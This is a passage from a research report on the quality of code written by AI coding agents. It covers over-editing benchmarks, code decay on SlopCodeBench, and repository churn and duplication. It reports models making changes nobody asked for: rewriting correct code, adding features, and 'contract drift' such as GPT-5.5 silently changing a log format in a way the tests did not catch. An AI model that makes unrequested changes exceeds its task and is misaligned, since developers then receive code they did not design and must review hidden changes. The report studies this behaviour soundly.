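Both measures use only repairs that pass the tests, since a model that changed nothing would otherwise look admirably restrained. Suppose the damage to the clean `mean` is a missing `not`, so that the guard reads `if xs:`. Putting the word back takes one insertion in a body of 16 tokens, a distance of 0.06. A model might write this instead:

```python
def mean(xs):
    total = 0.0
    for x in xs:
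        total += x
    return total / len(xs) if xs else 0.0
```

This passes both tests and is only four lines long. But turning the damaged version into it takes 17 token edits, and the new body has 22 tokens, so the distance is 17/22, or 0.77. The excess is 0.71, and the added complexity is 1.

Excess distance agrees well with developers' judgments of which repair is easier to review. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess distance in 94.8% of cases. Added complexity matched the majority's choice in 72.7% of cases.

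Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, with an average excess of 0.195. These are some of the results when the prompt simply asked for a fix:

| Model | Tasks solved | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.2% | 0.060 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 91.2% | 0.075 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 High | 86.3% | 0.097 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8% | 0.145 | 0.50 |
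| DeepSeek V3.2 High | 76.3% | 0.265 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.5 High | 82.3% | 0.299 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 0.395 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5 High | 71.3% | 0.438 | 3.83 |

In one task with a one-line error, GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation and code to resample a curve. The one-line repair passes the same five tests. Models also over-edit when fixing easier bugs. Among the types of damage most associated with over-editing, models repaired errors in slice bounds, as in `x[a:b]`, most often, yet those repairs had the largest excess, 0.353.

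Larger models don't reliably over-edit less than smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-Coder family from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The larger models generally solved more tasks, but excess distance rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. The increase is small, and the two averages cover different sets of solved tasks, so it doesn't show that size makes over-editing worse, but it is evidence against expecting size alone to fix the problem. Extra reasoning reduced the excess for some models and raised it for others. Asking models to preserve the original code helped more, as a later section describes.

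All the models in the table have successors, but differences between models remain. In Goel and colleagues' newer set, Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6%, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet.

### What the extra code does

To see what over-editing consists of, Zhu and colleagues collected 10,000 repairs by five frontier models, of which 8,195 passed the tests. They had GPT-5.5 label the 530 passing repairs whose excess was 0.5 or more, and a repair could have several labels. The code below is invented for illustration.

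| Pattern | Share | What the repair adds or changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalisation | 64.2% | Broad checks and fallbacks | `if not isinstance(xs, list): return 0.0` |
| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | A new solution in place of a local fix | `total = functools.reduce(operator.add, xs, 0.0)` |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Different outputs or side effects | `return round(sum(xs) / len(xs), 2)` |
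| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Plotting or reporting extras | `plt.grid(True)` |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Backup resources or hardcoded data | `except LookupError: stopwords = {"the", "a", "of"}` |

Contract drift is probably the most dangerous of these, because other code may rely on the old behaviour. In one case, GPT-5.5 had to repair a function that logged processor use as one record per line. Its version passed the tests but saved everything as a single JSON array, so a program that read the log line by line would stop working.

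These shares describe only the worst 6% of passing repairs. About a third of all passing repairs had no excess. GPT-5.5 labelled the 530 repairs and also wrote 213 of them, which affects the ranking. When its own repairs are excluded, defensive generalisation falls to 53.0% and data-flow rewrites lead with 69.7%. Five models relabelled a sample, and agreement was good for most categories but only moderate for contract drift, so that share is the least certain.

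Even when a minimal repair is known, comparing against it can mislead, because a bug may have several correct fixes. An annotator examined 100 high-excess repairs and judged that 79 contained unnecessary edits and 17 were valid alternative fixes, with 4 unclear. High excess therefore usually indicates unnecessary edits, but doesn't prove them.

### Precision and recall

The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) also plants bugs, but it counts lines and can give credit for a partial repair. Language models create the bugs, and a program may contain up to four. The benchmark has two main scores:

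```text
precision = edited lines that the fixes needed / all edited lines

recall = bugs fixed / bugs planted
```

To check whether a model fixed a bug, the software repairs all the other bugs with the reference fixes, inserts the model's edit for that bug and runs the tests. If the tests pass, the bug counts towards recall, and its necessary lines count towards precision. The benchmark's main set allows two more lines than the reference fix for each bug, so that a slightly longer repair isn't penalised.

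In the `mean` example, the bug is the missing empty-list check, and the clean patch is the reference. The clean patch edits two lines, both necessary, so its precision is 2/2 = 1. The sloppy patch edits thirteen lines, counting the replaced `return` once, so its strict precision is 2/13 ≈ 0.15. With the two-line allowance, at most four of those lines count as necessary, which gives a precision of at most 4/13 ≈ 0.31. Both patches fix the only bug, so both have a recall of 1.

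The allowance also makes the choice of reference matter less. If the reference were the one-line `(len(xs) or 1)`, the clean patch would have a strict precision of 1/2. With the allowance, its precision is 1 again, while the sloppy patch's is at most 3/13.

On the main set of 5,751 programs with one-line bugs, high pass rates often hid imprecise repairs, even though the prompt asked for minimal edits:

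| Model | Passes all tests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |

GPT-5.1-Codex has a higher pass rate than Qwen3-Coder, but well over half of the lines it edited were unnecessary. GPT-5.1-Codex and DeepSeek also have lower recall than pass rates, even though a program has to be free of the planted bugs to pass. This happens because a model can rewrite so much that the software measuring recall no longer finds an edit corresponding to each bug.

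These precision figures are somewhat low because the set leaves out programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. Including those programs raises precision to 50.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 56.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking. Precision varied similarly among newer models on a separate set of 484 programs with longer bugs, some from real repositories. GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3% and a precision of 60.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass rate of 85.1% and a precision of 77.8%. Letting models retry after seeing test results improved pass rates but generally not precision. Claude Code reached only about 50% precision.

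In a hand-checked sample of repairs that fixed every bug but had imperfect precision, 66.8% changed code that was already correct and only 9.8% added redundant guards. Such guards look much less common here than in Zhu and colleagues' study, but the two breakdowns are hard to compare. This one puts each repair in a single category, while Zhu and colleagues allowed several labels and looked only at extreme cases. Both studies find that rewriting correct code is common. An analysis tool that looks for wasteful patterns could easily miss these rewrites, since the new code may be tidy.

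### Benchmarks that don't notice extra changes

Planted bugs make over-editing visible, but most editing benchmarks only run tests on the edited code. *Edit, But Verify* (Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur, 2026) reviewed more than 150 coding benchmarks and found only two, CanItEdit and EDIT-Bench, that test edits to existing code with human-written instructions. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses requests that developers made while working. Of its 540 problems, 432 are translations of the 108 originals.

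The median EDIT-Bench problem has four tests, and in the typical problem they run only 40% of the file's code. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur could measure coverage for 91 problems. In 39 of these, the tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines. A model judged that 23 of those 39 test suites (59%) would miss extra changes outside the request.

One problem asks for dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the dropout layers. A model that added them correctly but also changed the size of the network's filters would pass, and the developer would get a different network from the one they designed.

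CanItEdit has a median of 13 tests per problem and nearly complete coverage. It also counts changed lines that no test runs, which it calls excess code. This measure catches an unused helper but misses a needless rewrite, because tests can run code that the task didn't require. In the four-line `mean` above, the tests run every line of the new loop, so none of it counts as excess.

### When the larger edit is right

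All these measures treat the existing code as worth keeping. That is a safe assumption when researchers have planted a bug in a correct solution, but in a real project the existing code may be the problem. Suppose five functions check for an empty list before calling `mean`, and somebody reports that a sixth doesn't. The smallest patch adds a sixth check. A better one might put the check inside `mean` and delete the other five. It changes six functions instead of one, but nobody who calls `mean` in future has to remember to check. It would have very low precision if measured against the smaller patch.

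Luo and colleagues' list of bloat patterns includes two opposite mistakes. One is fixing a problem in the callers when the cause lies upstream, and the other is refactoring in many places when a local change would do. Which one applies depends on whether the callers' problems share a cause, and that can't be determined from a line count.

An edit can also be too small. In one EDIT-Bench problem, the code defines `is_int` as a standalone function but calls it as if it belonged to a class. Given a vague instruction, the models changed a few lines of the algorithm without fixing the mismatch, and none of the 40 solved the problem.

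Forcing patches to shrink can also stop them from working. Luo and colleagues tried several existing ways of making patches smaller, and these methods reduced the number of tasks solved across four repair systems by between 49 and 217. A model they trained to shrink patches avoided that loss. Goel and colleagues removed every block that wasn't needed to pass either the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests. By the standard in the middle row of the earlier table, more than half of the removed blocks were necessary, and about 11% of the patches no longer solved the task.

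Some additions, such as tests, are worth having even when the task didn't strictly require them. Goel and colleagues planted small bugs in patched code and measured how many the tests caught. The tests that agents had added caught 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. Wang and colleagues point out that added tests also create work, because a reviewer has to check whether they capture what the user wanted. But a metric that counted them as waste would push agents to leave out useful tests.

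Planted bugs are least useful for judging feature work, because a new feature has no earlier correct version to restore, and two good developers may put it in different files with different designs. Zhu and colleagues' functions average about ten lines, so their tasks can't test whether an agent finds a project's existing helper, follows its architecture or reorganises old code when needed before adding to it.

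Goel and colleagues' results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks that mostly ask for features, show that unnecessary edits are harder to identify in feature work than in bug fixes. Code made up 58% of the extra edits on DeepSWE, compared with 21% on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark. Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks also tended to leave more code that the tests didn't need (a correlation of 0.59), while SWE-bench Verified showed almost no relation. Stronger models may add needless code, or they may handle awkward inputs that the tests don't cover, as a careful developer would. The tests can't distinguish between these explanations. On average, about 20% of the agents' code blocks weren't needed to pass the tests, compared with about 21% of the developers'.

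## Does code get worse as agents keep extending their own work?

Code usually gets worse as agents extend their own work, by the measures researchers have tried. Orlanski and colleagues had 15 models build programs in stages, each extending the model's own earlier code. Structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity in its most complex functions, rose in 77% of the runs. Verbosity, the share of lines that are wasteful or copied, rose in 75.5%. Human projects decay too, so it is harder to tell how much worse the agents are. It is also hard to tell whether the decay makes later stages fail.

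Tests on single patches can't show whether code gets worse as agents keep extending their own work. In SWE-bench, an agent makes one change to code that people designed and never has to build on that change.

### How SlopCodeBench works

SlopCodeBench has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196. The programs include a password manager, a spreadsheet grader and a route planner for a video game. At the first checkpoint, the agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives a specification for new features and its folder from the previous checkpoint.

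Nothing else carries over, because each checkpoint starts a fresh session in a new container (an isolated environment for running software) with no record of the agent's earlier conversation. The agent has to read the code to work out why a function exists, like a developer returning to an old project.

The specifications describe only behaviour that a user could observe, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. They leave out which functions or files to create, because that would give away part of the design. The agent never sees the tests, which also run the program only from the outside. SlopCodeBench is meant to measure the consequences of the agent's early decisions, which some other multi-stage benchmarks remove by swapping in a reference solution between stages.

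Each checkpoint has core tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows, and further tests for edge cases and error handling. From the second checkpoint on, regression tests also repeat the tests from all earlier checkpoints. This gives three solve rates:

| Solve rate | What has to pass |
|---|---|
| Core | The checkpoint's core tests |
| Isolated | All of the checkpoint's own tests |
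| Strict | All of its own tests and those of every earlier checkpoint |

Under the strict rate, if an agent mishandles an unusual file encoding at the first checkpoint and never notices, it fails every checkpoint of that problem, even if all the later features work. The rates are also lower because the researchers dropped any problem that leading agents could solve in a single attempt. The solve rates are therefore a poor guide to how often agents succeed at ordinary work.

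### How an early choice comes back

One problem, `code_search`, asks for a command-line tool that searches source code according to a list of rules. It has five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Find exact text and regular expressions in Python files |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Match code by its grammatical structure |
| 4 | Select code by its kind, and fix matches automatically |
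| 5 | Search Go, Rust and Java files too |

An agent might write something like this at the first checkpoint:

```python
for path in root.rglob("*.py"):
    text = path.read_text()
    for rule in rules:
        if rule["kind"] == "exact":
            matches = find_exact(text, rule)
        else:
            matches = find_regex(text, rule)
```

There is nothing wrong with this yet. A reviewer might even object to a more general design, since the tool supports only one language.

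The second checkpoint adds three file extensions for JavaScript and six for C++. The agent could replace `"*.py"` with a table that maps each extension to a language, or copy the loop for each new language. Both approaches pass the tests. With the table, adding a language for text searches at checkpoint 5 takes one new entry. If the agent had copied the loop each time, the program would have six loops by then, and the agent would have had to add each new kind of rule to all of them.

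The third checkpoint is harder. A rule such as `print($X)` has to find every call to `print` with one argument and report what `$X` stands for. The obvious regular expression, `print\((.*?)\)`, stops at the first closing bracket, so for `print(len(xs))` it reports `len(xs`. To find the right bracket reliably, the program has to parse the file into a syntax tree, but the existing functions receive only text. The agent can redesign how files reach the matching functions, or leave the old code alone and add another branch inside the loop.

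In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues reproduce, branches had accumulated in a single 117-line function by checkpoint 5, with one for each kind of rule, followed by more for the different sources of matches. Lead author Gabriel Orlanski says that in the benchmark's first release, almost every agent passed the first two `code_search` checkpoints, but progress stopped at the third.

But a tidier structure doesn't guarantee a better program. GPT-5.4 replaced the inline logic that GPT-5.2 had used for `code_search` with a clean lookup table, but Orlanski found that it also dropped two features, including support for search patterns that span several pieces of syntax.

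### Results for 15 models

No model solved any problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict rate at 14.8% (29 of the 196 checkpoints). The table shows seven of the models, with erosion and verbosity averaged over all checkpoints.

| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
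| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | 0.76 | 0.51 | $0.74 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | 0.75 | 0.44 | $3.17 |
| Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 | $2.17 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | 0.73 | 0.47 | $0.34 |

The better models usually got the main features working but missed less obvious cases, so their core rates are much higher than their isolated rates. Across all the models, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the start of the problems to 35.5% at the end. Over the same span it rose from 2.5 times the isolated rate to 5.4 times, so the isolated rate must have fallen from about 26% to about 7%.

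The average cost of a checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2. The average number of functions with a cyclomatic complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7, and the complexity of the worst function rose from 27.5 to 69.0. Any growing program will gain some complex functions. The rise in erosion is better evidence of decay because erosion is measured as a share of the whole program.

The data give little support for the idea that the decay caused the failures. The correlation between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint was −0.018, which is practically zero. The number of lines had a somewhat stronger correlation with that pass rate, at −0.212. GPT 5.4 and Kimi K2.6 had the same strict rate even though their erosion scores were 0.51 and 0.76.

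Later checkpoints may simply be harder, as the third one in `code_search` is. Researchers could separate that difficulty from the effect of worsening code by giving agents the late checkpoints with clean starting code and checking whether the agents did better. Orlanski and colleagues did not run that comparison.

*EvoClaw*, a benchmark by Deng and colleagues (2026) that Orlanski and colleagues cite, scores agents pass/fail on 98 milestones from the histories of open-source projects. Agents' pass rates fell from 80% to 38% when they had to build each milestone on their own earlier changes. This drop doesn't show that the code had become sloppy, because a bug from one milestone can break the next even in a well-designed program. That explanation would fit the BOBA study, in which agents struggled mostly because of mistakes they hadn't noticed. EvoClaw's agents also start from a project that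 people designed, so the benchmark is less useful for measuring the effects of a poor initial design.

### More copying, but the same bad habits

Duplication grew by 96% over the course of a problem, while the number of wasteful patterns per line, such as redundant checks and single-use variables, grew by only 0.3%. This suggests that an agent's line-by-line habits hardly change, but that it increasingly copies existing code instead of reusing it.

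A rough calculation suggests that copying could account for most of the rise in verbosity. Clones make up about 10% of lines on average for the 15 models on Snorkel AI's leaderboard. If that share nearly doubled over a typical problem, it rose from about 7% to 13%, or 6 percentage points. Verbosity rose by 1.44 points per checkpoint, which is also about 6 points over a problem of average length. Copying would explain somewhat less of the rise if some copied lines already counted as wasteful.

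A tool that reports only warnings per line would therefore miss most of the decay. If an agent copies a 100-line block that contains 20 wasteful lines, the copy has the same proportion of waste as the original, so the program's average may not rise. But the next developer now has to keep both blocks consistent.

A problem called `forge` shows how code can get worse inside a single function. At the first checkpoint, Opus 4.7 wrote a `main` function of 38 lines with a complexity of 13. The function read the command line with `argparse`, from Python's standard library, which accepts both `--role admin` and `--role=admin` without extra code. By the eighth checkpoint, Opus had removed `argparse` and parsed the options by hand, with a separate branch for each spelling. It repeated this pair of branches for each of seven options instead of writing a shared helper.

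Each pair contains three decisions, so the seven options account for about 21 of the 79 decisions that `main` gained. Much of the rest came from a long chain of conditions that chose what to run for each resource type and command. `main` ended up with 240 lines and a complexity of 92. Its mass under the erosion formula grew about 18-fold.

In *Coding Agents Are Lazy Patchers*, Orlanski writes that agents usually copy and paste when they should reorganise the code, which produces enormous functions. They also overlook code they have already written. In an interview with Snorkel AI, he describes a problem where agents write a calculation at checkpoint 1 and the specification explicitly tells them to use it at checkpoint 5, but models often rewrite it from scratch and get it wrong. Starting a fresh session at each checkpoint makes such lapses more likely, but the function is still in the folder,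 where the agent can find it.

Different models degrade code in different ways. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski found that Opus 4.6 tended to copy code and let it sprawl, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both produced oversized functions.

### Comparison with human projects

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects, each at up to 30 randomly chosen commits (saved sets of changes). The table compares the latest version of each project with the agents' programs across all checkpoints. It groups the projects by GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity.

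| Code | Sample | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 stars | 114 projects | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 100 to 1,000 stars | 124 projects | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 stars | 120 projects | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 stars or more | 115 projects | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| All human projects | 473 projects | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Agents' programs | 2,869 checkpoints | 0.44 | 0.68 |

Only 18 of the human projects were more verbose than the agents' average. One was Hugging Face's `transformers` library, which repeats code for each family of models and scored 0.451.

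The earlier objection about comparing small programs with mature projects applies here too. If size and age explained the gap, hobby projects should score worse than famous ones, but the four groups score about the same. This only partly answers the objection, because star counts don't measure size or age. A little-known project may be large and ten years old.

The programs also do different jobs. Many SlopCodeBench problems ask for tools that interpret commands, file formats or small query languages, and such tools need a lot of branching. Even among well-known human-written projects, erosion varies from 0.209 for the web framework Flask to 0.441 for the scientific library SciPy. A fairer test would have people solve the same 36 problems.

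The main prompt required agents to meet the specification but didn't mention clean code, and nobody reviewed the results. Prompts requesting cleaner code lower both scores considerably, as a later section describes, so at least part of the gap isn't due to a fixed limit on what agents can do.

The comparison of growth rates is weaker. Verbosity in the agents' code rose by 0.0144 per checkpoint and erosion by 0.0264. In the human projects, the median increases per sampled commit were 0.0022 and 0.0053, so the agents' code seems to decay five to seven times as fast. But a checkpoint adds a substantial set of features to a small program, whereas the gap between two sampled commits might contain one typo fix in a young project or a year of work in an old one.

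Program size distorts the rates further. If a developer adds 1,000 lines with a verbosity of 0.44 to a 1,000-line program with a verbosity of 0.19, the program's verbosity rises to 0.315. If the same lines went into a project of two million lines, about the size of the largest in the sample, verbosity would rise only from 0.19 to 0.1901. The new code is equally verbose in both cases, but the rise in the small program is about a thousand times as large.

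Comparing whole histories may be more informative. The researchers sampled about 29 commits per project, so at the median rate a human project's verbosity would rise by about 0.06 from the first sample to the last. By this rough estimate, the agents' programs gained about as much verbosity in five or six checkpoints as human projects do over their entire recorded history.

Verbosity tends to increase in both human and agent code, and the two differ more in how fast it increases than in whether it does. Of the human projects with at least five sampled commits, 68% ended up more verbose than they began, compared with 75.5% of agent runs. The gap is wider for erosion, which increased in 53% of human projects and 77% of agent runs.

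Some of the recent "human" code probably came from AI tools. To check, the researchers compared commits from before and after January 2024 in 321 of the projects. The median project's verbosity was 0.002 higher in the later period, and its erosion was 0.014 higher. They consider this consistent with a small increase in sloppy code after AI assistance became common. But the increase in erosion is less than the typical human project would gain over three sampled commits, so ordinary ageing could explain it.

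### Have newer models improved?

Snorkel AI's leaderboard listed 34 runs in November 2026, without identifying who carried out each one. Several used models released after the paper. The verbosity scores for the older models now match the paper's, unlike those in the earlier release discussed above, so the new scores should be comparable with the human figures. The column for lines that match wasteful patterns is an exception, because it shows 89% for GPT 5.5, whose total verbosity should include those lines but is only 32%.

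| Model and reasoning effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT 6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT 6 Sol, extra high | 13.3% | 28.1% | 68.4% | 0.75 | 0.36 | $2.64 |
| GPT 6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 25.5% | 67.9% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
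| Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |

The best strict rate has barely moved. GPT 6 Astra scored 16.3%, solving only three more checkpoints than GPT 5.5, which could easily be chance. Repeated runs of the same model can get very different results. In 21 early runs on three problems, Orlanski found that the spread in pass rates for new features, relative to the average, rose from 0.12 at the first checkpoint to 0.39 at the last. He attributes this to the compounding effects of early decisions, although the relative spread would also rise if the average pass rate fell.

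Verbosity has improved much more than erosion. At extra-high effort, GPT 6 Astra has a verbosity of 0.16, below the human average of 0.19, so leading agents no longer all write more verbose code than people do. Its erosion of 0.56 is still well above the human average of 0.34, and GPT 6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion on the leaderboard. Newer models seem to avoid many of the wasteful line-level patterns of older ones but still write large functions.

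Erosion was lower with more reasoning effort in all three pairs in the table, but the strict rate rose in only one. At extra-high effort, Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.50, but the model cost about four times as much to run and solved three fewer checkpoints. The scores are averages over whole runs, so they don't show whether a model's code decays more slowly or just starts out cleaner.

Opus 5 isn't on the leaderboard, but HumanLayer, a company that works on coding agents, has benchmarked it separately. HumanLayer developer Dex Horthy believes that unattended agents still turn healthy codebases into unmaintainable ones, according to *Dex Horthy*, a September 2026 article from the Agentic AI Foundation. He bases this on SlopCodeBench data and a failed experiment at the company. The article promotes a conference talk, so it is better evidence of what an experienced practitioner thinks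 than of how quickly newer models' code gets worse.

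## What do churn and duplication in real repositories show?

Repository histories record what happened to code that people merged into real projects, whereas benchmarks such as SlopCodeBench measure what agents write when nobody reviews it. GitClear, a code analytics company, has used these histories to argue that AI is making code more repetitive and shorter-lived. Studies that separate AI-written code from human code give this claim only weak support. Their results conflict on how long AI-written code lasts, and one large study found less copying in it than in human code. The stronger evidence of harm comes from whole projects, which became more complex after adopting an agent, largely because they contained more code.

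### How to calculate churn

The basic formula for churn is:

```text
churn = new lines changed or deleted within the window / all new lines
```

If a team writes 1,000 new lines and revises 55 of them within two weeks, churn is 5.5% (55/1,000). Each row below changes one part of that calculation.

| Version | Calculation | Churn |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week window, new lines only | 55 / 1,000 | 5.5% |
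| 30-day window, in which the team revises 25 more lines | 80 / 1,000 | 8.0% |
| Denominator includes 1,000 old lines that the team edited or deleted | 55 / 2,000 | 2.8% |
| Tool counts 100 lines moved to another file as deleted and rewritten | 155 / 1,100 | 14.1% |

Researchers became interested in churn because it is linked to defects. In 2005, Nachiappan Nagappan and Thomas Ball found that churn relative to component size predicted how many defects parts of Windows Server 2003 would have, while the raw number of changed lines was a poor predictor. They measured changes between releases, so their result may not apply to lines that developers revise within two weeks.

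### GitClear's figures

The best-known figures on churn and AI come from *Coding on Copilot* (Harding and Kloster, 2024), which classified 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023. About two-thirds came from companies that share their data with GitClear and the rest from open-source projects. A line counts as churned if a developer pushes it to the shared repository, then reverts or substantially revises it within two weeks. Copied lines are identical lines that a single commit adds in several places. The last column below gives the report's commits per committer.

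| Year | Churn | Moved lines | Copied lines | Repositories | Commits per committer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.3% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 497 | 30 |
| 2021 | 3.6% | 24.8% | 8.4% | 643 | 35 |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 20.5% | 9.4% | 993 | 39 |
| 2023 | 5.5% | 16.9% | 10.5% | 1,294 | 47 |
| 2024 (projected) | 7.1% | 13.4% | 11.6% | – | – |

Based on the raw counts, the churn rate is churned lines divided by all changed lines, including deleted and moved ones. For 2023, that is 2,952,912 / 53,444,702 = 5.5%. Dividing by added lines alone would give 13.1%.

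The 2024 row is a projection from the 2022 and 2023 figures. Harding and Kloster asked a GPT-4 model to fit a quadratic curve to them, but two points aren't enough to determine a quadratic. The result is the same as extending a straight line, since churn rose by 1.56 percentage points in 2023 and adding that rise again gives 7.09%.

The report also gives a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but this is based on only four yearly data points, and the usage figures are rough estimates (zero in the first two years, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023). Many things that grew over those years would match about as well. For example, the number of repositories in GitClear's sample has a correlation of 0.95 with the same estimates, using 10% for 2022.

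The sample grew between 2020 and 2023, and most of the repositories in the 2023 data were not in the 2020 data. If the added repositories were younger projects that change faster, average churn would rise even if no team had changed how it worked.

GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does. Between 2021 and 2023, moved lines fell by about a third as a share of all changes because developers made more changes of other kinds. The number of moved lines was 9.04 million in both years. Moved lines per committer fell by 19%, so refactoring probably declined somewhat, but less than the drop in share suggests.

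GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) covers 211 million changed lines up to 2024 and advertises "4x more code cloning". LeadDev, a publication for engineering leaders, cited the same research when it reported an eightfold increase during 2024 in duplicated blocks of five or more lines. The two figures may use different baselines or definitions, so they shouldn't be treated as interchangeable.

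In June 2026, GitClear and the software company GitKraken released an analysis of 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. The figures below are from LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026).

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Moved code, as a sign of refactoring | −70% |
| Duplicated blocks of at least five lines | +81% |
| Error masking, such as handlers that suppress signs of unexpected input | +47% |
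| Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year | −74% |
| Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |

Churn is no longer the most alarming part of the series. Bill Harding, GitClear's chief executive, told LeadDev that it had risen "only somewhat".

The duplication data begin in 2023, although LeadDev describes the rise as relative to pre-AI times. More than a million people had already used Copilot on a personal licence by February of that year, according to the GitHub announcement that Harding and Kloster cite. The comparison is therefore between moderate and heavy use of AI.

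The rise in error masking is consistent with *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, which found that broad exception handling was the most common single fault in AI-written code, at 8.5% of all issues. But the trend over time can't show that AI is the cause, because AI-assisted commits made up only a quarter of the commits in GitClear's latest data, and the mix of projects, languages and developers may have changed over the same years. GitClear also has a commercial interest in these findings, since it sells tools for detecting the problems it reports.

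GitClear's *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* came closer to isolating the effect of AI by using records from Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code to measure how much each developer used it. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, heavy users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users and 9 times as much churn. That works out to between 0.9 and 2.25 times as much churn per durable line. The *Atlas* attributes part of the productivity gap to differences in which developers use AI most. The same could be true of the gap in churn.

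### Picking out the AI-written code

Researchers have to identify AI code before they can compare it directly with human code. Mao and colleagues identified AI files through comments in the code. They searched GitHub for 11 tool names combined with six words such as "by" and "using", then removed comments that mentioned AI for other reasons.

The results earlier in this report came from comparing whole files. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, make a stricter comparison from the same 19,816 AI files. They identify which function or file each comment refers to, and take the human code from the same repository before its first known AI commit. They also match the samples by language, location and length where they can. In manual checks, 87 of 100 extracted functions and 98 of 100 extracted files were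 AI-generated.

| Measure | Whole files: AI | Whole files: human | Stricter: AI | Stricter: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicated lines | 18.7% | 25.9% | 14.3% | 27.6% |
| CodeQL alerts per 1,000 lines | 12.8 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 13.6 |

The stricter comparison reversed the result for alerts, although one might expect removing unmarked AI code from the human group to widen the original gap. Complexity was again similar in the two groups. Many differences were statistically significant, which is easy to achieve with tens of thousands of samples, but they were small.

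Human code still contained more duplication than AI-written code. GitClear measures change over time, not the difference between AI and human authors, so this result doesn't directly contradict its findings, but it does make it harder to blame the whole rise in duplication on AI. In most of the comments, developers credit general-purpose models such as ChatGPT, so the result may not hold for agents that edit a project on their own. Developers who credit an AI tool may also check its work more carefully than those who don't.

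Mao and colleagues found that files in AI commits had more follow-up edits, more contributors and more accumulated churn after 30 and 90 days, though there was little difference after 7 days. A small subset of commits accounted for much of the increase. A two-week churn measure could easily miss this delayed effect.

The selection of human commits may explain part of the difference. These commits came from stable periods, in which a project's size varied by no more than 20% of its final size, but the AI commits didn't have to meet this requirement. Files probably change more often while a project is growing quickly, whoever wrote them.

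*Debt Behind the AI Boom* identifies AI code by the names that many coding tools leave in a commit's author field or in a "co-authored-by" line. The researchers found about 302,600 AI commits in 6,299 repositories this way and ran analysis tools on the files before and after each commit. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one issue.

The AI commits removed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced. But they introduced more correctness issues than they fixed, and about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed. The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether developers would have done better.

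### How long does agent-written code last?

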